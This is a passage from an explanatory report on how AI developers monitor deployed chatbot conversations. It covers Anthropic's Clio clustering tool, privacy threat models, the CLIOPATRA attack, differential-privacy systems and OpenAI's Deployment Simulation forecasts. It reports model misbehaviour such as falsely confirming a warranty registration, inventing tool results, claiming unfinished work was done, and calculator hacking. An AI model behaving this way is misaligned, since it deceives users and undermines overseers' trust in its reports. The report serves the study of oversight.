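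These breakdowns require the service to store the version, the server and the type of task with each trace. Reddit posts don't include these details, but a report sent from inside the product can include all three along with the conversation. Engineers can then compare the report with the list of changes made that day.

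## How labs analyse conversations in bulk without reading them

Finding out what a user wanted or why they objected requires reading the conversation. Staff can't read millions of conversations a day, and users tell chatbots things they would not want staff to read. Anthropic addressed this with Clio, a tool in which Claude reads the conversations and researchers see only group descriptions and totals. Clio produced the Stanford study's friction figures. Anthropic announced it in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compares the tool to Google Trends, which shows what people search for in aggregate.

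### One question's path through Clio

Suppose Anthropic takes 100,000 conversations and wants to know whether the user had to ask again in each one, and why. In one of them, a customer pasted a shop's returns policy into Claude and asked whether she could still return a kettle that came on the 3rd. Claude overlooked the date, so she asked again.

Anthropic can sample conversations at random, which gives long and short ones equal weight, or sample Claude's replies at random and keep the conversation each reply came from. Sampling by reply favours long conversations, so it overrepresents people who repeat a request, because their conversations are longer. If 10% of conversations contained a repeated request and had five replies each, and the rest had one reply each, sampling by reply would raise the apparent share with a repeated request from 10% to about 36%.

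The first half of the question has a yes-or-no answer, so Clio can use it to screen conversations. If Claude answers "yes" for 14,000 conversations, it then answers the second half for each of them in at most two sentences, leaving out names, places and other proper nouns. Its answer for the kettle conversation might be, "The user had to ask again because the assistant overlooked a delivery date." Anthropic calls a fixed question like this a facet. Some facets, such as the number of turns, need only a simple program.

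A smaller language model converts each answer into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then sorts the answers into k clusters. It starts with k central points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its answers, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. "Overlooked a delivery date" and "missed a deadline in the first message" should end up in the same cluster, although they share few words. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret because people who coordinate misuse could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice. With k at 140, the average cluster here would contain 100 answers.

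Claude names each cluster after reading 50 answers from inside it and the 50 nearest answers outside it, so that the name captures what sets the cluster apart. The kettle conversation might fall under "Assistant overlooked details the user had already given". Claude then groups the 140 clusters into broader ones, assigns each cluster to the best match, and renames the broader clusters to fit their contents. The number of clusters shrinks by roughly the same factor at each level:

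clusters at one level ÷ clusters at the level below = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1)),

where L is the number of levels. Three levels that start at 140 clusters and end at 10 would have about 37 in the middle.

Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both limits because one person can have hundreds of conversations. Finally, Claude rates each cluster's name and description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and a rating below 3 counts as a failure. A description that named the kettle shop would get a 2.

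The analyst might learn that 1,900 conversations belong to the cluster about overlooked details, and could compare languages or versions of Claude, but can't open any of the conversations to see whether Claude really overlooked something.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. A company needs only a sample to track a common problem, so it can use a language model even if running one on every message would be too expensive, as Alex Kim said of Claude Code.

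### How accurate the labels are

Tamkin and colleagues had people check each stage separately. Half of the material came from random conversations and half from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged as potentially harmful.

| What people checked | Accurate for random conversations | Accurate for flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 200 conversations | 93% | 98% |
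| Names of 183 clusters | 99% | 96% |
| Names of 183 or so broader clusters | 95% | 99% |

Summaries failed mainly on long conversations that covered several subjects. About 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. If summary errors and clustering errors are independent, roughly 90% of ordinary conversations get both an accurate summary and a suitable cluster.

The team also tested the whole process on 19,476 conversations that Claude wrote about 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, whereas random guessing would get 5%. On a similar set about harmful subjects it got 84% right, which the team attributes partly to Claude's evasiveness and partly to overlapping categories. The team gave Clio the list of subjects in both tests, so the results show that it can sort conversations into known categories, which is easier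 than discovering unexpected ones. When Clio had to create its own categories, most were sensible, but it filed many geopolitics conversations under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Real conversations are probably messier than the ones Claude wrote.

Anthropic warns that these accuracy figures apply to questions about a conversation's subject. The 2024 tests did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings, which a monitor needs to ask. It is easy to see that the customer's conversation is about a kettle, but judging whether she had to ask again requires knowing what she wanted and whether the first answer provided it.

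Labels are easier to trust when they can be checked against an independent record. In its study of Claude Code users, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with automatic logs and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. Labels for why a person asked again can't be checked this way, because no such log records the reason.

### Clio's uses in safety work

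For safety investigations, Anthropic runs a version without the minimum sizes or the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

Clio can expose misuse that no single conversation reveals. In one case, it grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless alone, but staff investigated and, in late September 2024, found a network of automated accounts producing spam (Anthropic's announcement of the tool, *Clio*, 2024). Staff also removed accounts that had used an identical elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these accounts varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text.

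Anthropic also used Clio to look for problems nobody had thought to test for. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations where Claude did so. Before that year's US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about politics or voting and Clio to group them for staff to review. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

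Clio can also find mistakes in the classifiers that Anthropic uses to flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and clusters where they disagreed pointed to possible mistakes. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for CV advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The team treated Claude's ratings as correct, although Claude can be wrong too.

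The spam, reselling and election cases concern users' conduct. The classifier check concerns Anthropic's own filters, and its examples also involve what users asked for. Only the computer-use launch was likely to reveal misconduct by the model, and even there the reported results were better safety measures and action against accounts. If Claude had told thousands of people that a 30-day refund period was 14 days, none of their conversations would have broken a rule, so Anthropic would have had to use Clio to look for something different to find them.

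### Outside researchers write the questions

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups ask their own questions, several about how Claude behaved and how users reacted. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and that had expertise it lacked.

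The work began in February. Each group proposed a study and wrote its facets, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them so the tool could handle them. The groups then tried the facets on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers, and had a last chance to revise. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied conversations from the Claude website, while METR studied Claude Code sessions from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

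Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before passing on the results. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations, and told the researchers why. They shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The researchers then had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft.

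The contracts let Anthropic object to a draft only over privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information, or research accuracy. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups described the method, but it could not block a conclusion for being unflattering. It kept the final say over what data to share.

In Oxford's early results, users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed with them. If Claude was right to refuse, a monitor that counted pushback as failure would penalise good behaviour. METR checked one of the judgements it relied on, Claude's estimates of how long tasks take, against known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated.

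### What the trial runs could and could not catch

In their first trial, Shao and colleagues at Stanford found that Claude Haiku 4.5, the model answering their questions, agreed with their own labels only 56% of the time. They then refined each question on ten WildChat conversations, which is a small test. A question that gets the wrong answer a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about 6% of the time, and more often if the researchers had adjusted the wording to suit those ten.

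A larger trial on 10,000 WildChat conversations measured whether the answers varied. If H is the entropy of the answers (a measure of how evenly they are spread) and K is the number of possible answers, the score is

H / log K.

The score is 0 when every conversation gets the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. The question about whether friction was productive scored 0.75, which shows that its answers varied between conversations but not that they were correct. A model that answered at random would score close to 1. The trial also showed that the model tended to choose 3 on some five-point scales, so the team switched to six-point scales, which have no midpoint.

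Anthropic's researchers often spend weeks refining a question on Claude conversations. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They relied on WildChat to refine their questions instead. Its users tend to make casual and creative requests, which helps to explain why some of the questions worked poorly on Claude data. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the cluster descriptions misleading.

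### How the method exaggerates problems

The most predictable mistake is to require an answer when the conversation doesn't warrant one. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking Claude to infer every user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading suggests a preference for sitting still. Similarly, requiring a criticism of Claude will produce one even when none is warranted.

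Screening reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose users really had to ask again in 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations, and the screening question has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Claude would answer "yes" for 4,500 of those conversations and for 9,500 others, which gives the 14,000 in the earlier example. Users would have had to ask again in only 32% of these. Claude would still write a reason for all 14,000, unless the second question also let it answer that the user had not needed to ask again. Without the screening question, it would write 100,000 reasons, 95% of them for something that had not happened.

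Cluster descriptions can also make ordinary behaviour sound worse than it was. Claude names clusters under instructions not to hesitate to describe harmful subjects, and to slightly favour names that clearly describe harm when it forms broader clusters. This helps safety staff find real abuse, but it also causes more false alarms. Claude also tends to report a problem when asked about harm. In Anthropic's examples, agreeing with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A cluster's name may therefore describe its worst conversation better than its typical one.

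Cluster size is also a poor measure of how common a problem is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in Claude's wording can split one behaviour across several clusters. Each conversation can belong to only one cluster per facet, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on the Claude website cover more than one topic. In the released data, some clusters combine unrelated activities because Anthropic merged groups that were too small to publish separately.

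Anthropic recommends giving Claude an explicit option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first. It advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and to use the written clusters only to learn what each category contains. It strongly advises against using cluster names as evidence of how often harm occurs.

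A developer who wanted to track repeated requests could therefore ask the same yes-or-no question every week. Even an inaccurate question can reveal a change if its error rates stay constant. With the figures above, a rise in genuine cases from 5% to 7% would raise the share of "yes" answers from 14% to 15.6%. But if the developer replaced the model that reads the conversations, and specificity fell from 90% to 88%, the share would reach 15.9% even if genuine cases stayed at 5%. The developer would need to run both models on the same conversations before comparing the weeks.

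### How other companies classify conversations

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by Chatterji and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers sorted interactions into fixed categories, including good, bad and unknown. GPT-5 classified messages by topic, user intent, satisfaction and whether they concerned work, according to co-author David Deming's newsletter. No person read the messages. To compare use between groups of people, the researchers worked in a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

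By mid-2025, good interactions with ChatGPT were more than four times as common as bad ones. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports a ratio of about seven to one for self-expression but only about two to one for multimedia and technical help. Users find faults in code more easily than in comforting advice, so this difference doesn't establish that ChatGPT was better at personal conversation than at technical work.

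People also find it hard to judge satisfaction from a transcript. According to a commentary on the methods of Chatterji and colleagues, human raters who labelled 149 WildChat conversations to check the classifiers barely agreed on interaction quality (a kappa of 0.13). Matching labels that people disagree on doesn't show that a classifier is accurate. The classifier might still detect differences between large groups, since errors on individual conversations can partly cancel out. In support of this, a passage of the study quoted by National Review reports that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than those asking ChatGPT to produce something, both on the classifier and in users' direct feedback.

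OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' survey answers to automatic labels for the emotional content of their conversations. The system kept the labels but not the text. The survey was a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions, which users could ignore. OpenAI could therefore compare what people said about ChatGPT with how they used it, but only for those who answered.

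Anthropic's regular reports on the economic effects of AI instead estimate whether Claude completed the task. For the January 2026 edition, Claude analysed one million conversations from its website and one million transcripts from other companies' software. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the success rate fell as tasks became more complex. This measure doesn't require users to react, but it misses failures that Claude doesn't recognise.

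Microsoft and Google have mainly studied what people use AI for. Tamkin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that identified 25 broad categories of use. In July 2026 Google published ATLAS, a study of about 15 million de-identified interactions with its Gemini models. According to Axios' *Google: AI adoption at work is broad* (2026), automated systems first separated work from other activities, then matched the work to 4,000 tasks in 800 occupations. These categories could help a developer adjust for changes in the mix of tasks, but they don't show whether an answer was right.

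Fixed categories make studies easier to compare if the companies use the same ones. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* warns against comparing Google's figures for automation directly with Anthropic's, because the two companies define automation differently and study different products. Fixed categories can also hide local habits. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use, applied OpenAI's 24 categories and then grouped each country's conversations from scratch. This second grouping showed religious questions, online earning and other uses that the standard list had folded into general categories.

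### Who can check the results

Readers see only the studies that companies release, and a company might publish a ratio of four good interactions to one bad but withhold a ratio of four to three. Anthropic concedes that AI companies' published analyses often answer the companies' own questions, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data. They cite Gabriel Nicholas, who called in 2024 for researchers to have access to such data. Even a very large study can leave out important uses. ATLAS, for instance, excludes Google Workspace, Gemini Enterprise and the content of tasks from paying API customers.

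The 2026 pilot partly answers this objection. Outsiders chose the questions, Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, and the aggregate results are public. People outside Anthropic can therefore check the researchers' arithmetic, but not the labels behind it, and Shao and colleagues expect a small number of their labels to be wrong. Their labelling model and the product they studied both came from Anthropic, so a blind spot shared by the company's models could affect both the answers and the assessment of them.

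An outside team could check the labels using a small sample of the archive. If it could read 400 randomly chosen conversations from users who had consented, it could estimate how often a yes-or-no label was right to within about five percentage points. The estimate might not hold for everyone, because people who consent may have different conversations from people who refuse. But it would give outsiders a measured error rate for questions about the model's behaviour in the conversations it covered, which they could not get from the pilot.

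## How well the privacy protections hold and what they cost in detection

The fifth premise is that a developer can analyse traces without breaching users' privacy or losing evidence of misbehaviour. These two aims conflict. For example, a complaint about a false warranty confirmation helps an engineer most when it gives the product, the date and the exact reply, but those details could identify the customer.

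### What counts as a breach

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of its pilot with outside researchers, including a threat model that lists four harms a data release must prevent and states what kind of attacker the release must withstand.

| Harm | What the attacker learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity linkage | That an identifiable person used Claude, or what they discussed with it | A named person asked Claude about their bankruptcy |
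| Attribute disclosure | A sensitive fact about an identifiable person, even if the data never states it | A particular person is seriously ill |
| Small-group disclosure | A fact about the members of a small, recognisable group | Something sensitive about one local congregation |
| Organisational disclosure | An organisation's non-public activity | A company's unannounced product |

Anthropic assumes that the attacker is an outsider who sees only what it publishes. It bases this attacker on the "motivated intruder" of the UK's data protection regulator, a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. It also assumes that the attacker has the best AI models available and knows how the tool works, including the questions each study asked. An attack can succeed without identifying one specific person. Narrowing a cluster to twenty real people could matter if the cluster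 is about ending a relationship, though it hardly matters if the cluster is about swimming.

The threat model covers only data that Anthropic shares with outside researchers. It does not cover the company's internal use of the tool or the security of its servers, including the risk of stolen logs.

Anthropic hides any group with too few users, but readers can sometimes work out what it has hidden. In the threat model's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it leads to one of the four disclosures. The hidden conversation is also the most useful one for detecting failures.

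### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic gave the threat model and the clusters it was about to publish to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on request, to try to identify users or violate the threat model in some other way, and it did not succeed at either.

The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description included distinctive details of the software. Anthropic does not consider this a violation, since nobody could connect the project to a particular user. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, change how Claude writes the descriptions, and run the team's linking method itself on future releases.

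This is reasonable evidence that an outsider can't easily identify people in this release. But it comes from one team working for two weeks. Anthropic's staff had already read and edited the clusters, so the result does not show how well the automated protections work alone. The team also received finished clusters, so it could not test what happens when an attacker influences the conversations used to build them.

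### An attack on a copy of Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that possibility on a copy of Clio they built themselves, not on the live system. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat, then played an attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom and wanted to learn the target's disease.

Guessing from those facts alone was right 22% of the time. With 1,000 conversations in the system, the attacker could extract the disease from up to 65% of the targets' conversations, and was nearly always right when it claimed to have done so. The result depended heavily on which language models ran the copy, and with Claude models the figure was 17%.

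Larger samples protected privacy better. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, 26 of the 100 targets were exposed in a sample of 1,000 conversations, compared with two in a sample of 100,000.

Annamalai and colleagues also ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 descriptions that gave away a target's disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score, partly because they contained no names. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters from 5,000 Claude conversations. But that audit used ordinary conversations, whereas this attack was designed to defeat the safeguards.

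When the three reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. The attacker must get their own conversations into the sample. According to the threat model, this is possible but extremely difficult, because Anthropic reveals the sampling period only after a study and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. The threat model covers malicious researchers separately and relies on review of their study designs.

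Annamalai and colleagues object that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could combine the two roles, because a researcher knows the study's questions in advance. They think the protection depends on how impractical it is to insert what might be millions of conversations. The attack also requires the target's conversation to be in the sample. If a study samples one conversation in 400, the attack fails 399 times in 400 for that reason alone. The experiment therefore shows that several layers of filtering can fail together, but not that anyone could learn a chosen Claude user's diagnosis today.

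### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces such judgements about attackers with a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect what a company publishes. Take two sets of conversations, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. An analysis M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

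Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in E] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, such as one in 100,000. If the extra conversation is the kettle customer's, an ε of 0.1 means that including it can make any published result at most 1.11 times as likely, ignoring δ. At an ε of 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at 10 it is about 22,000 times, which is very little protection.

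A company can publish a count under this rule by first adding a random whole number z to it, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|). This noise is typically about 1/ε in size, which is one conversation when ε is 1 and ten when ε is 0.1. In the frustration example, the published counts might be 71 low, 27 medium and 2 high, and readers could no longer tell whether any user had been very frustrated.

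A minimum cluster size depends on how many people a group appears to contain. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that fabricated inputs can make a group look larger than it is. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits the influence of each real conversation even if an attacker wrote all the others. It also doesn't rely on a language model to leave out names.

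Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania, a differentially private system from Google. When Claude models ran the system, 65% of the attacker's claims were correct at an ε of 50 and 48% at an ε of 25, compared with 100% on Clio. With another family of models, all the claims were still correct at an ε of 50. Both settings give unusually weak privacy guarantees, and the researchers chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's privacy check.

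Urania's guarantee also protects each conversation separately, whereas people usually want protection for everything they have said. For someone with 20 conversations in the data, an ε of 1 per conversation becomes an ε of 20 for that person, and e^20 is about 485 million.

### What the noise costs

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a counterpart to Clio. The system groups conversations with a noisy clustering method, then uses a language model to pick keywords from a fixed list for a sample of conversations in each group. It adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's description from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations.

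The team ran Urania on the LMSYS logs and compared its topics with those from a simplified Clio that has no formal privacy guarantee. Without noise, Urania captured 91% of the simplified Clio's topics. Each value of ε below is the total across the separate steps.

| Total ε | Share of topics captured |
|---|---|
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Yet when a language model compared descriptions from the two systems, it chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. An analyst who read only the surviving descriptions would find them good and might not realise how many topics were missing. Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that Urania's purpose is to reveal broad uses such as drafting emails or planning holidays,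 but a developer looking for an unusual fault needs the topics that disappear first.

Deciding on the questions in advance preserves much more information. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe a system that starts from the analyst's questions, sorts every conversation into relevant categories, and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. They tested whether a model could answer factual questions about WildChat using only each private system's output. At an ε of 1, the model got 6% right from Urania's output and 63% from SHIP's.

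The comparison's design favours SHIP, since Urania was built for open-ended exploration and the reference answers used the same three-level categories as SHIP. Raising ε to 10 reduced the noise but barely helped Urania, which scored 7%. SHIP scored 59% at that setting, so noise was not the main obstacle for either. SHIP also did poorly at recovering long sequences of topics within a conversation. A monitor that looked for a sequence of reactions, such as a correction, a repeated request and then an exit, would probably have the same difficulty.

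Common traces can remain detectable even under very strong privacy protection. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which users made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Among other features, they measured "full reprompts", in which the user discards an image and starts again with the same or nearly the same request. In conversations about viral trends, these were about twice as common as requests for a small change.

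The simple method of adding noise gives an error of about 25 conversations at an ε of 0.04, which hardly affects a count of 100,000. Repeated requests are harder to interpret, because people may want another version of an image they liked. Tucker-Ray and colleagues read no individual prompts, so they could not check whether this was the reason.

Google's "provably private insights" system is designed to stop staff from reading the raw data, which noise in the published figures cannot do. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, a transcription app on Google's Pixel phones. The phone encrypts a transcript so that only approved programs can open it, inside secure hardware that Google cannot inspect. A language model running there can answer a question such as "is the user frustrated?", and only noisy totals leave the hardware.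 Outsiders can check which code runs, but the hardware has known weaknesses.

The published example sorts transcripts by topic at an ε of 1, so it does not show how well the system detects frustration. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the privacy guarantee as covering each user, but Cheu and colleagues specify that it covers each upload. It therefore gives a user the full guarantee only if their device uploads only once in the period.

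### Why a rare failure disappears

Suppose an assistant falsely confirms a warranty registration in one conversation in 100,000. A sample of about 250,000 conversations, the size used in each of Anthropic's pilot studies, would contain 2.5 such cases on average, and about one sample in twelve would contain none. A minimum cluster size of two would protect almost nobody, and any minimum large enough to protect users would hide the failure. The figures for a minimum of 50 are as follows.

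| How often the failure occurs | Expected cases in 250,000 conversations | Sample needed to expect 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,300 | 192 | 65,000 |
| 1 in 6,000 | 42 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 5 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.025 | 500 million |

The first two rates are the ones Anthropic reported for severe reality distortion and severe action distortion. Even at those rates, a sample of 250,000 would reveal severe reality distortion but probably not severe action distortion.

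These figures are optimistic because they assume that every case ends up in the same cluster. False confirmations about kettles, visas and dental appointments might be split across three clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious, and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Anthropic deliberately excludes topics raised by fewer than a minimum number of people, because such a topic may be specific to one person. Google's system also withholds rare topics. Tandon gives an example in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* in which the system releases the counts for reminders and business meetings but withholds the count for an alien encounter.

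Differential privacy needs a threshold of its own when the categories come from the data, since the mere appearance of an unusual category could reveal that someone had raised it. SHIP's threshold is

τ = 1 + σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that normally distributed noise exceeds with probability δ. If σ is 5 and δ is one in 100,000, a category needs a noisy count of about 22 to appear. SHIP partly makes up for this by having a model suggest further categories from general knowledge. That helps only if the model thinks of false warranty confirmations, and a true count of two or three would still be lost in the noise.

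### Recovering rare failures

The simplest remedy is a larger sample, and the cost of computing need not rule it out. At the 2024 price of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, running Clio on 5 million would cost about $2,400. That estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens, but a coding agent's session can be far longer. Doubling the minimum doubles the sample required, so Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums will make rare failures harder to find. Under differential privacy, a larger sample also makes the measured rate more accurate, because the noise stays the same size while the true count grows.

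A developer can also screen a very large number of conversations and cluster only the matches, much as Anthropic selected conversations about politics before the 2024 US elections. Suppose a classifier flags conversations in which users report that something never happened even though the assistant had confirmed it. There are 100 such cases among 10 million conversations, and the classifier finds 80 of them. If it wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, those 80 are mixed with about 10,000 false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000, there are only about 100 false alarms, and the real cases could form a visible cluster.

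The filter's false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the rate of the failure it looks for. Someone also has to think of the failure before writing the filter, so filtering is poor at finding unexpected failures.

Anthropic's safety investigations already run without the minimums. That makes rare failures easier to find, but users' privacy then depends on access rules and on staff following them. The Imperial College audit did not test the rules or whether staff follow them.

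A user's report avoids the conflict between privacy and detection. If the warranty customer sends her conversation to the developer with a complaint, she has agreed that someone may read it, and no minimum applies. One report can be enough if it contains a claim the developer can check. Reports also let engineers read conversations that privacy controls would otherwise keep from them, as in Anthropic's 2025 investigation of its server faults. But if the failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations and 1% of the affected users report it, the developer receives one report per 10 million conversations. Users who never discover the deception, or who like the answer, don't report it.

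Privacy review also takes time. Anthropic published results in August from conversations in April and May. It says that protecting privacy and the researchers' independence made the pilot slow by the standards of an AI lab. Internal analyses can be faster, but a three-month delay would be too long for a system meant to warn of severe harm.

### Traffic that the analyses leave out

A detection method can't find failures in conversations it never receives. Anthropic's pilot left out all Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API. Its Claude Code study also left out consumer users who had not opted in to data sharing. Google's Recorder analysis covers only people who switched on a sharing setting. A company may also leave out temporary chats, which it keeps only briefly.

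Some analyses also drop conversations that are hard to classify. Tucker-Ray and colleagues removed those that fitted none of their categories or contained too little information. This is reasonable for a study of common uses, but a monitor that did the same could discard conversations in which something odd happened.

Most of these exclusions have good reasons, including contracts and users' own choices, but the missing conversations probably differ from the rest. Businesses use the API to run agents that update records, send messages and handle payments, often without anyone reading each reply. Their failures can affect many people who never see the model's output, and automated processes don't leave traces such as rephrased requests or complaints.

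People have more reason to avoid leaving a record when they discuss health, sex, crime or despair, so temporary chats and the conversations of users who opted out may contain more about these subjects. If so, the conversations that are analysed would under-represent harmful advice on them. Programmers who work on confidential code may also be more likely to opt out, which would hide some of the most consequential mistakes coding agents make. No published comparison shows how large these differences are, because measuring them would require analysing the excluded conversations.

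The effect could be large. If half of all conversations are excluded and a failure is ten times as common in that half, the analysed half would contain only one in eleven of the failures, and the developer would underestimate the overall rate by a factor of 5.5.

The kettle shop's assistant would fall into this gap. The shop would reach the model through the API, so a study of the developer's own chat website would miss its customers' rephrasings and complaints. Anthropic's safety investigations cover some API traffic, but not traffic from trusted organisations whose agreements bar the company from retaining their data. Under such an agreement, only the business that runs the assistant has the traces, and the developer learns of a failure only if the business looks for it and reports it.

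## Grading the model's replies instead of the user's reactions

A developer that holds the logs can also have a grader judge the model's replies instead of users' reactions. In the warranty example, both customers thanked the assistant, so their reactions did not show which confirmation was false. A grader could identify the false one if it saw the registration system's error message directly above "Done, your kettle is registered." Graders can also judge replies that no user has seen, so a developer can look for misbehaviour before releasing a model.

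### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI described a method of this kind, Deployment Simulation. It has five steps.

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
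4. Graders look for each kind of misbehaviour on OpenAI's list, including any that the audit has added. The share of replies they flag is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders read replies from real use, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

Suppose the old model told the kettle customer that she had 14 days, and she answered, "No, your website gives 30 days." If OpenAI picks her original question for the new model to answer, it discards the old model's wrong answer and her correction. She never sees the new answer, so she can't react to it. If OpenAI picks her correction instead, the new model responds to it, but nobody counts the correction as evidence of a failure.

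Williams and colleagues, who tested the method at OpenAI, write X → Y for replies by model X to conversations taken from model Y. If graders flag a share r(X → Y) of those replies, and later flag a share r(X) in real use, the error is the larger of two ratios:

error = max( r(X → Y) / r(X), r(X) / r(X → Y) ).

A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies has an error of 1.5 if the rate in real use is either 15 or 6.67 cases per 100,000.

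### How accurate the forecasts were

The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in its 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Eleven were kinds of unsafe content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine concerned honesty. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, replaced them in April after improving the simulation, and only then looked at the results.

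| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
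| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the releases, the median error was 1.5. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that ranked them sensibly would correlate well.

The method did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of unsafe content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and simulation predicted the direction of 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right about seven. However, three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, simulation was right about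 nine of ten and the usual test about seven. Only four of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts, and simulation was right about all four.

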